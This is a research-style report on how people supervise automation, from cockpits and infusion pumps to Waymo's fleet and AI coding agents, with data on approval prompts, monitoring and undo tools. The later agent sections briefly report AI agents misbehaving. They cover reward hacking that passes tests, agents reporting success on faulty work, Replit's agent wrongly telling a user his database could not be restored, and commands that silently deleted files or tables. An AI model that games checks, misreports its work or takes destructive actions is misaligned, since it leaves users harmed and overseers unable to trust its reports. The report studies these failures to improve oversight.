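A common argument is that people would review actions well if the software asked less often and only about things that matter. The best evidence for this is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These figures show that people engage with some approvals, but not that they notice dangers, since a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong colour for a button.

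Asking for approval less often may not be enough. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either of the other methods. People who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which left the decision to a prompt, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions.

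Users are not very good at deciding which actions should trigger a prompt. A system that learns from their past clicks would do no better if they clicked out of fatigue, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Agent developers or a company's administrators are better placed to choose the defaults, because they can see which actions have caused harm across many users.

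A classifier can make the remaining prompts much more relevant. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If the user has to approve every action, one prompt in 100 is about a dangerous one. If the user only has to approve actions flagged by a classifier, and it flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones (an assumed rate), the user sees about 29 prompts, nine of them about dangerous actions. The user then has far more reason to read each prompt, because there are fewer of them and nearly one in three is about something dangerous.

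But a user who can overrule the classifier may approve dangerous actions that it flags. If the user refuses only 13.6% of them, about one of the nine will be stopped and the other eight will go ahead. The classifier would block all nine if nobody could overrule it. Asking the user is therefore better than blocking only if the user can judge the action well, or if blocking harmless actions would cause serious problems.

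No published test shows how well people judge these rarer, flagged requests. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the prompt has to give them enough information to judge the request. Salerno and colleagues propose that the prompt should state whether and how the user can undo the action, and require an extra confirmation if they can't. For a request to delete a database, the prompt might show the database's name, the number of records in it and the date of the last backup.

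## Monitoring machines and stepping in

A well-chosen action can still go wrong after it starts. A pilot may approve a sensible turn and then hit turbulence that knocks the autopilot out of the turn, or a nurse may start a correctly programmed pump whose tube later kinks. While the action runs, the supervisor has to notice any problem, identify it, and respond before it causes harm.

### What the supervisor needs to see

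A supervisor needs to know which mode the machine is in, how far it has got, what it will do next, and how close it is to a limit. A *mode* is a setting that determines what the machine controls and how. For example, an autopilot may hold the aircraft's altitude in one mode and make it climb in another.

| What the supervisor needs | Airliner | Infusion pump | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Labels on the main flight display | "Running", "paused" or "standby" | Automatic or manual control |
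| Progress | Aircraft symbol on the route line | Volume delivered so far | Position on the planned path |
| What comes next | Next waypoint and the modes waiting to take over | Time until the bag is empty | Commands still in the queue |
| Deviation | Alert on leaving the chosen altitude | Alarm for a blocked tube or air in the line | Gap between planned and actual path |

Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, explains that cockpit labels show active modes in green and, below them in white, the *armed* modes, which will take over when some condition is met. When an armed mode becomes active, a box surrounds its label for about ten seconds. Pilots need this cue because a typical airliner has about 25 modes, and many mode changes happen without anyone touching a control.

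Crews can still miss a mode change, as they did in two incidents that pilots reported in 2007. In one, a first officer cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe accidentally switched it from holding altitude to climbing. Neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded, when the aircraft was 250 feet too high. In the other, turbulence from another aircraft changed the mode during a turn. The crew was about 70 degrees off course by the time they learned of it from air traffic control's heading correction.

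An alarm can also come late. An infusion pump detects a blocked tube by the rise in pressure. Suppose the tube can stretch to hold an extra 0.5 ml before the pressure reaches the alarm limit. The alarm then sounds after 18 seconds at 100 ml an hour, but only after half an hour at 1 ml an hour, and the patient receives no drug in the meantime. If the nurse then straightens the tube without first releasing the pressure, the trapped drug enters the patient all at once.

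A display that showed the pressure rising would give earlier warning than an alarm at a fixed limit. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, found that operators often have to track such changes themselves. Some drone operators circled important values on their screens and wrote down the starting figures to compare later. Smallman and Cook propose a small symbol for each value, with a bar showing its distance from normal, a triangle showing its direction, and a bold outline if it is getting worse. The symbol stays grey until the value reaches the alarm limit.

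They were seeking a patent for this symbol but did not report a test of it. In their earlier experiments with naval displays, people who saw a computer-generated list of changes did far better than people who watched the live picture. People who were given an instant replay did worse than those who had the live picture alone. Any such summary depends on designers choosing the right values to track, and a supervisor who relies on it may be slow to notice a problem elsewhere.

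### What airline pilots looked at

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published an experiment in 2007 that measured how well pilots monitor their automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Twenty pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Equipment tracked their eyes, and someone working with the researchers sat in the other pilot's seat. After the flight, the pilots took a test on how the automation works.

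The researchers introduced several events, including a change of runway and new altitude restrictions. Three times, they replaced a mode label with one that made no sense for that part of the flight. The false label stayed up for several minutes but did not affect how the aircraft flew.

The pilots spent only 2.5% of their time, or about a minute and a half of the hour, looking at the mode labels (Sarter, 2024, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*). They preferred the instruments that showed what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude. Their glances at the labels were also shorter, averaging 0.40 seconds compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display.

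Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the share of mode changes that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds:

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot made the change | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

Pilots therefore most often missed the changes that most needed attention, although the differences are modest. They also failed to check about a third of the changes they had made themselves, so they would not have noticed if they had pressed the wrong button.

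Pilots could look at a label without understanding it. They looked at a false label 31 times and said it was wrong only once. This is partly excusable, because the aircraft was flying normally and the instruments they trusted showed nothing wrong.

Another planted event shows why the labels still matter. A change of cruising altitude put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. The speed and altitude were right for cruising, so only the label, "VNAV ALT", revealed the problem in advance. Four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that they had the correct mode, while nine others looked at the label and did nothing. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

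A label such as "will not descend" would have required less knowledge. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing has presented a similar design that uses labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" and has only seven modes.

Mumaw's talk shows that the team had finished collecting the experiment's data by February 2000, so the results describe only the cockpits and training of that time. The pilots also lacked a real colleague who might have caught what they missed. However, Björklund and colleagues found a very similar figure in a 2006 study of six full crews flying a Boeing 737 simulator. About 40% of the mode changes for which the researchers had eye-tracking data went unviewed for at least 20 seconds.

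The crews in Björklund's study were supposed to look at each change and then say it aloud. They called out only 146 of 521 changes, and in 114 of those cases the pilot spoke before looking at the label, announcing what they expected to happen.

### Current guidance for pilots

*Flightpath Management* (2022) contains the US Federal Aviation Administration's current advice to airlines, which is not legally binding. One pilot flies while the other monitors, but both must know where the aircraft is and where it should be. Airlines should train crews to recognise the parts of a flight when a deviation is most likely or when there is least time to correct one, and to plan other work around those parts.

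The guidance on mode changes is fairly flexible. Some airlines found that calling out every change worked until crews got busy and stopped doing it. They now require a callout only if a change is unexpected or comes at a critical time, such as during an abandoned landing. This is a sensible use of attention, but it relies on pilots noticing unexpected changes, which is what they did worst in the simulator.

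Some airlines use another procedure, called "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene". One pilot confirms an entry in the flight computer with the other, activates it, and then watches the mode labels and the aircraft's response. Either pilot steps in if the aircraft doesn't respond as intended. These steps are almost the same as those in Shneiderman's pattern, but they were developed from accident reports.

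The FAA also recommends that the monitoring pilot escalate in stages when the flying pilot lets the aircraft drift, first describing the deviation, then suggesting a correction, and finally taking the controls. If the flying pilot ignores two successive challenges, the monitoring pilot might say "I have control, going around" and abandon the landing. When the pilots agree on this beforehand, a junior pilot doesn't have to decide in a few seconds whether overruling a captain is acceptable.

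How much this guidance improves monitoring is unclear. In a 2024 review for the FAA, Sarter concluded that existing recommendations mostly describe the desired result without explaining how to achieve it. She also found that the two pilots look at nearly the same instruments during an approach, when they could be covering different ones. Mumaw and colleagues say that telling pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

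### Why attention fades

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, and to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. More recent research cited by Mumaw and Billman has found that performance can drop within 15 minutes.

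People at work rarely stare at one dial for two hours, as Mackworth's volunteers did. In a 2015 study, Casner and Schooler observed pilots doing ordinary monitoring. The pilots missed things because other tasks interrupted them or their minds wandered, and their performance did not decline steadily over time. They could partly choose when to daydream and tended not to do it at important moments, so asking people to monitor for a short, well-defined period is more realistic than asking them to stay constantly alert.

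Alarms are the usual remedy, since they let people do something else until there is a problem. But people get used to frequent alarms, as they do to security warnings. This is called *alarm fatigue*. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a US children's hospital for another 2015 study. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about patients' vital signs required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded to the next one.

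Workload may have caused some of that delay, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms probably has more to do. The delay was also a fairly reasonable response to alarms that were almost never important. A hospital can do more by reducing the number of needless alarms than by telling nurses to hurry. For example, a monitor could wait a few seconds before it sounds, so that a reading that recovers by itself causes no alarm, though this would also delay genuine alarms by a few seconds.

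### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the parts they understand well, which leaves the operator to do the parts nobody knew how to automate and to take over when the automation fails.

Taking over from the machine is difficult. The operator has had little recent practice, because the machine normally does the work, and may lack an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a failure doesn't have that time. The situation also requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has gone wrong.

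Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe the same two losses, of awareness and of skill, in military air defence. In both Gulf wars, the US Patriot missile system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But it also misidentified some aircraft, and Patriot units fired on their own side.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot counteracts the resulting roll, and the flight feels normal. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to control an aircraft that tends to roll over. The FAA's standards therefore encourage designers to warn the pilot before the autopilot disconnects. Rosenkrans says specialists call this principle "bark before bite". The pilot can then take control deliberately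 and with a firm grip.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the most spending on training. Her argument is about which skills people keep, and is not evidence that automation makes systems less safe overall. An autopilot that fails once in a pilot's career may leave the pilot badly prepared for the failure and still prevent many more accidents than it causes. But the argument does show that designers cannot assume a person is competent to take over just because they are sitting at the screen.

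### Pause, stop, correct or take over

| Intervention | What it does | What the supervisor must understand | Time needed after noticing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the action so that it can continue later | That something may be wrong | About a second to press the button, plus the machine's stopping time |
| Stop | Ends the action | That continuing is worse than leaving the job unfinished | The same, but cleaning up may take hours |
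| Correction | Changes a setting while the automation keeps working | What is wrong and which change would fix it | Seconds to minutes |
| Takeover | Gives a person direct control | The whole situation, and how to do the job by hand | Seconds to take hold, and much longer to regain good control |

Pausing requires the least understanding, so it should be the easiest control to reach. To correct the automation, an operator must first diagnose the problem, but can then keep using the automation's help. If an autopilot is not following the planned descent, the pilot can select a simpler mode and set the rate of descent directly. If the aircraft begins an unexpected turn and starts to climb, the FAA advises disconnecting the autopilot at once and flying by hand. Sometimes the best choice is to do nothing, for instance when the automation has already begun the right maneuver to escape dangerous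 winds.

A single figure for takeover time can be misleading, as research on automated cars shows. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. But in a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, or roughly a kilometre at the same speed. A designer who allows only enough time for drivers to grab the wheel will hand over control far too late.

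A takeover also pulls the person who was monitoring away from that task. The FAA notes accidents and incidents in which one pilot took the controls, the other kept trying to fly, and nobody was watching the flight path. The guidance therefore calls for pilots to announce every transfer of control and for the pilot who gives up the controls to start monitoring.

### When stopping is dangerous

A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The nearest equivalent to a pause is circling at a safe height, which works only while the fuel lasts.

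Other actions can be dangerous to stop partway. If a pump is delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the pressure can fall within minutes of the pump stopping. A surgeon who stops a robot halfway through cutting a knee still has to finish the operation, so the team needs the instruments and skill to do it by hand. A factory robot that stops while pressing someone against a wall keeps them trapped, so rescuers need a way to release its brakes and push the arm back.

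Designers should decide what the machine does after a stop at each stage of an action. The stop button should show what will happen, such as "stop now" or "finish this cut, then stop", because a person in a hurry may assume the wrong one. An infusion pump might sound an alarm a few minutes before the bag runs out, so that a nurse can replace it without interrupting the infusion.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

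A standard formula, from work by Olsen and Goodrich in the early 2000s, gives the number of machines that one person can supervise:

*number of machines = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time*

Unattended time is how long a machine can work well without help, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can supervise (20 + 4) ÷ 4 = 6 robots. The supervisor spends four minutes on each robot in turn and returns to the first after 24 minutes, just as it needs help again.

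This leaves the supervisor no spare time and works only if the robots need help one after another. If all six need help at once, the last one waits 20 minutes, and the average wait is 10 minutes.

Queues form even without such a coincidence. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which the unattended and attention times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and four minutes.

| Robots per supervisor | Average wait for attention | Share of time the supervisor is free |
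|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 min | 53% |
| 4 | 2.6 min | 40% |
| 6 | 5.7 min | 19% |

With six robots, the supervisor is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits nearly six minutes on average. A manager who looked only at the idle time might add a seventh robot. Whether the wait matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime, since a robot vacuum cleaner can sit still for six minutes but a drone that is low on fuel cannot.

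People also need time to notice a machine's request and remember what the machine was doing. In a 2008 study, Cummings and Mitchell added such delays to a simulation of one person supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, mainly because of time lost when the operator did not realise that a drone needed attention. Under management by exception, which should reduce the queues, the number still fell by 36%. The formula is therefore best read as an upper limit.

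### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo employs "fleet response" agents, who answer questions from cars that can't resolve a situation themselves.

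The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

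The capacity formula no longer held during the power cut because many cars sent requests at the same time and each car sent them more often. In the robot example, if unattended time dropped from 20 minutes to four, one person could supervise only (4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2 robots, so someone in charge of six would have three times as many as they could handle.

Sharing requests among a large team does not solve this. A team can handle random variation because most machines don't need help at the same time. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update affects every machine at once. It may also cut off the supervisors, as the loss of mobile networks threatened to do here.

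Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. This is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but when many cars do it together, they block the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake or during a fire. Some of the stopped Waymos were also blocking each other, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

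Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. A test of one car at one dark traffic light could have gone perfectly, so to find the problem, Waymo would have had to test the whole fleet and its agents in a simulated power cut.

Waymo said afterwards that it would improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as an early precaution and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Whether cars can safely request confirmation less often depends on how many of those checks had changed what a car did. If agents nearly always said yes, the checks added delay but little safety.

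One answer could also cover every request with the same cause. An agent who has confirmed that the power is out across a district could tell all the cars there to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and then turn to the cars with a different problem. A wrong answer would affect many cars, so the decision deserves more than a single confirmation, and perhaps a second person. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and co-wrote the drone study, told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

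## Monitoring, reviewing and undoing the work of AI agents

Watching an AI agent protects its user less than watching an autopilot protects a pilot. A pilot can see a wrong turn on the map within seconds, but an agent that deletes the wrong rows from a spreadsheet may carry on and report success, and the error may only turn up weeks later in someone's budget. Many users now leave the agent alone and check its work afterwards.

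### Seven stages of supervising a coding agent

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Sheridan's five functions fit this kind of work. The researchers observed 19 experienced developers, who each worked on a task from their own project with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers built a framework from the first eight sessions and revised it over the other 11.

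| Stage | What the developer does | Sheridan's function |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria, often with the agent's help | Plan, plus the first round of teaching |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Inspects the finished work, runs tests and tries out the result | Part of monitoring |
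| Teach | Sends follow-up instructions to correct a problem | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Intervene |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that the agent will read next time | Learn |

Developers alternate between monitoring and waiting while the agent runs. If they see a fundamental problem, they stop the agent and return to planning. Otherwise they review the result, and they review it again after each round of teaching or fixing.

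Initial teaching merged into planning because the agent can read the plan. Sheridan's operator decided what should happen, then translated the decision into commands the machine could execute. A developer writes the goal in ordinary language, and that text is the instruction. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching". Skipping the translation saves work, but translating forced the operator to be precise. A thermostat needs a specific temperature, whereas an agent will accept a request as vague as "fairly warm" and guess what the developer means. Another participant said that such guesses became visible only during review.

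The researchers had shown participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the result. But Sheridan's cycle includes neither waiting nor a separate review, so seeing it would have made participants less likely to add them. This makes the two additions fairly convincing.

Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026. In 30 of the threads, they tagged 1,114 passages by stage. Review accounted for 366 and monitoring for 73. People may write more about review because it gives them more trouble, so these counts do not measure how developers spend their time.

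Some developers in the threads also automate parts of the supervision. One used a hook that runs the most relevant test after every edit, so that the agent can detect a mistake before building on it. Another had several models from different companies check each other's work, reasoning that they would miss different errors. A third kept a file in which the agent records its mistakes. This may help the agent next time, but it doesn't ensure that the developer learns anything, which was the purpose of Sheridan's last function.

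### Why developers rarely watch live

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control:** settings, prohibitions and standing instructions that apply before any task begins.
- **Co-planning:** working out the approach with the agent and splitting the task into small pieces.
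- **Real-time monitoring:** following the agent's actions and stepping in.
- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the finished work.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and the others glanced at it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through worked poorly. One developer found that the agent would not get back on track, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

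Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Tasks have grown since then, which gives people more reason to watch but also makes watching more tedious. The waiting stage in the later study suggests that the tedium often keeps people from watching.

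When reviewing an agent's work, developers found code they had not written slow to read, and they had to reread it after each correction because the agent might have changed other parts too. To save time, some treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed, or trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

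Relying on the plan is the riskiest of these shortcuts, because agents often depart from their plans. Passing tests are better evidence because they run the code, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

### What usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage logs to compare Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

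Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can steer the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have worked differently from the start.

Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19%, the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements, so these interruptions do not necessarily mean that something had gone wrong.

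In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent at a similar rate, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They objected to its response after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often. This fits the interviews, in which most checking happened after the agent had stopped.

None of these figures measures what share of the agent's errors users caught. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, and 32% of those interruptions are corrections, they correct the agent mid-run in about 3% of turns. That would be three-quarters of the problems if 4% of turns needed correcting, but only a tenth if 30% did. The logs cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because users don't interrupt to correct errors they haven't noticed. Anthropic could measure the catch rate in its test of permission prompts only because the researchers had planted the dangerous commands.

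The figures on approval and interruption are also out of date, because they come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code made auto mode the default for most individual users and teams. Many people now see few approval prompts, regardless of experience.

### Long runs, many agents and unreadable logs

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In February 2026, Anthropic cited METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In April, *SWE-chat* cited METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Code, and models have improved since then.

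The 12 hours measure the task's difficulty, and the agent may finish much sooner. A reviewer could therefore receive a day and a half's worth of skilled work at once, with about an even chance that it is wrong. Even if checking takes only a tenth as long as doing the work, the review would last more than an hour.

Some failures are also hard to spot. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention *reward hacking*, in which an agent produces the right output for the wrong reasons. Reward hacking is more likely than an ordinary mistake to get through a routine check, because an agent that games a test produces work that passes it.

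Monitoring, reviewing and undoing agents' work is harder when one person supervises several agents at once. Longer runs leave more time for other agents but also produce more to review, so the capacity formula for robots gives fewer agents per person than the long unattended times suggest. A person reading one agent's log is also not watching the others. In five of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users could not easily intervene once the agent had started, so watching would help them little.

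Human involvement is also less common on complex tasks. Anthropic studied actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

The logs are hard to read because they mix the agent's explanations with commands, error messages and the full contents of files. They are also long. In one set of 100 real sessions, the log up to the point where the user objected averaged about 54,000 tokens (word fragments). That is equivalent to roughly 40,000 words of ordinary prose, which would take more than two and a half hours to read.

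### Reports that point to the evidence

An agent's short final report on its own work is weak evidence, because a model that misunderstood the task can repeat the mistake when it describes the result. A more useful report would list the important decisions the agent made without asking the user, and link each one to the command, file or message that shows it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well AI models can find such decisions. They built three sets of 100 software examples:

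- In the first, they deleted several requirements from a task description. The monitoring model had to find behaviour in the finished code that the description no longer specified.
- In the second, they left the description alone and changed five behaviours in the code. One such change might replace an exact comparison of answers with a looser one, which alters what a score means.
- The third used real sessions from *SWE-chat*, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model had to identify the decision that the user was about to question.

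Eight models received either the original material or a version organised by the researchers' software. For a session log, the software groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, separates the current task from earlier ones, and keeps a link to every original entry. It uses fixed rules, so no model can distort the evidence at this stage. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, where 1 is perfect.

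| What the score measures | Original material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the code behind a missing requirement | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Finding the code that departs from the description | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Finding evidence of the decision the user questioned | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Organising the material improved all three scores for every model. But in the third set, even the best models found none of the key evidence in 39% of sessions. Models did worse on longer logs. With the original material, three models found evidence in an average of 67% of the sessions in the shortest third, but only 42% of those in the longest. Organising the longest logs raised that average to about 53%.

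On the second set, the organised material helped GPT-5.6 Sol locate changed code, raising its score from 0.46 to 0.67, but did not improve its explanations of what had changed.

The second set contains only changes that left the project's existing tests passing, so a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have missed all 500 departures. A new test aimed at the changed behaviour exposed each one. Tests can replace a lot of reading, but the user should make sure they cover the behaviour that matters most.

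Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, examples derived from the validation data had leaked into the training data, which made a model's score appear to improve. In another, a check of an online service had passed because it reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Codex alone disclosed none of the five problems, while Codex with the added reviews disclosed all of them. Five chosen cases cannot show how often the reviews would work. The main experiments measured models rather than people, so they do not show whether users would read the evidence and act on it.

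### Checking what actually changed

The user can compare the files, database or application before and after the work instead of relying on the agent's account. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated copy and reports its effects before deciding whether to allow the command. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record of what the command did.

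Two examples show why a command's effects matter more than its wording. In the first, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, but the tool also replaced a source file with a one-line comment. In the second, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had asked for. The report exposed the damage, and the agent then found a safe way to do each job.

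Many applications have no copy in which to test an action first, so the check has to come afterwards. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that click and type in ordinary applications. It keeps three lists for each task. The *desired state* contains what should become true, the *preserved state* contains what must stay as it is, and the *observed state* records what the applications currently show. A separate checker reads fresh screenshots, and the task counts as finished only if the observed state satisfies both other lists.

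The second list is unusual because plans seldom include the many things an agent should leave alone.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks, using the same model throughout. TaskVM met every requirement on 21 tasks, an agent that acted directly did so on 18, and one that planned first did so on 17. A lead of three tasks could easily be due to chance. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, roughly nine minutes per task instead of four. The checker and the agent ran on the same model, so they may misread a screen in the same way. Where an application offers a reliable record, such as a list of sent messages, ordinary software can check it faster and more dependably than a model reading screenshots.

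### Checkpoints and undo

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the user can return to. Programmers have long used version control for this, and an agent can save a checkpoint before each stage of its work. A checkpoint restores only what it contains, so returning a project's files to yesterday's version does not restore a database that the agent changed or recall a message that it sent. It can also erase edits a colleague has made since then, so the system should show what a restoration would overwrite.

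TaskVM sorts actions into three groups. A *reversible* action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leaves no trace once undone. A *compensatable* action, such as sending a mistaken announcement, has lasting effects that a second action, such as a correction, can offset. An *irreversible* action, such as a completed payment, has no remedy within the system. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it would reverse and marks those it can't. The software should provide this information because an agent's account may be wrong. For example, Replit's agent told its user that he could not restore his deleted database when he could.

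An agent may have already prepared its next click when the user pauses it and changes the goal. TaskVM numbers each version of the instructions and discards any action the agent prepared under an earlier version. In the benchmark, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six tasks that tested restoring. The two simpler agents had no restore function and succeeded in none of their eight attempts.

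In a separate study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise replays of recorded runs. They rated TaskVM higher for trust (5.5 against 4.4 out of 7) and for control over recovery (5.6 against 4.6). Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, compared with two with the chat interface. But TaskVM did not improve the measured success rate. With each interface, people's interventions had succeeded by the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored cases.

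In that comparison, 36 of the 37 people succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces, 18 with each, and the other person succeeded with neither. This pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance, so the score may depend on something other than the interface, such as which task each person got. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the interfaces were equally good, but it also doesn't support the idea that undo controls make people better supervisors.

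Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, although a model classified the actions and could not always see the surrounding system. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would include about four. A person can examine four actions carefully, so it is practical to let an agent do the reversible work unattended and stop before each irreversible action.

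### Undoing a postponed briefing

Suppose a project manager asks an agent to postpone Tuesday's client briefing by one day. Yang and colleagues use a similar example, in which a flight booking must not change. The manager lists the new date as the desired state and marks the flight and the guest list as protected. The agent changes everything else and reports that it has finished. The manager then checks the calendar and finds the briefing on Wednesday of the following week.

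| Effect | Can the manager undo it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the slides | Yes | Restore the earlier file, then enter the right date |
| Calendar entry | Mostly | Correct the date, though guests receive a second notice |
| Room booking | Only if the room is still free | Book it again or find another |
| Announcement to the team | Partly | Correct it, though some people have already read it |
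| Email to the client | No | Send a correction and hope the client reads it in time |

Sending the email is irreversible because nobody can make the client forget it, but a correction can fix a wrong date. If the agent had also attached an internal budget, a second message could not undo the disclosure. The harm a sent email can do depends on its contents, so a label based only on the type of action would understate some risks and exaggerate others.

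The agent could have avoided most of this by working in a different order. It could have first changed the slides, reserved a room for the new date while keeping the old one, and drafted both messages without sending them. Checking the new date against the request, or having the manager glance at the draft email, would then have caught the error before anyone outside the project saw it. If saving the calendar edit automatically notifies the guests, that edit should also wait until after the check.

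After correcting the error, the agent has to check the whole result again, including the protected items. The flight and guest list should be unchanged, and everyone who received the wrong date should have received the correction. The calendar should contain only one briefing. An agent that adds the right entry without deleting the wrong one would pass a check that looks only for a briefing on the right day.

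## Testing whether supervisors catch errors

A manager who glances at a draft email may not notice that a briefing has moved by eight days instead of one. The most direct way to find out is to put wrong dates into some drafts and count how many the manager catches. Douglass and colleagues tested nurses' double-checks by planting errors, and Anthropic did the same with permission prompts.

### Why approval rates and ratings are not enough

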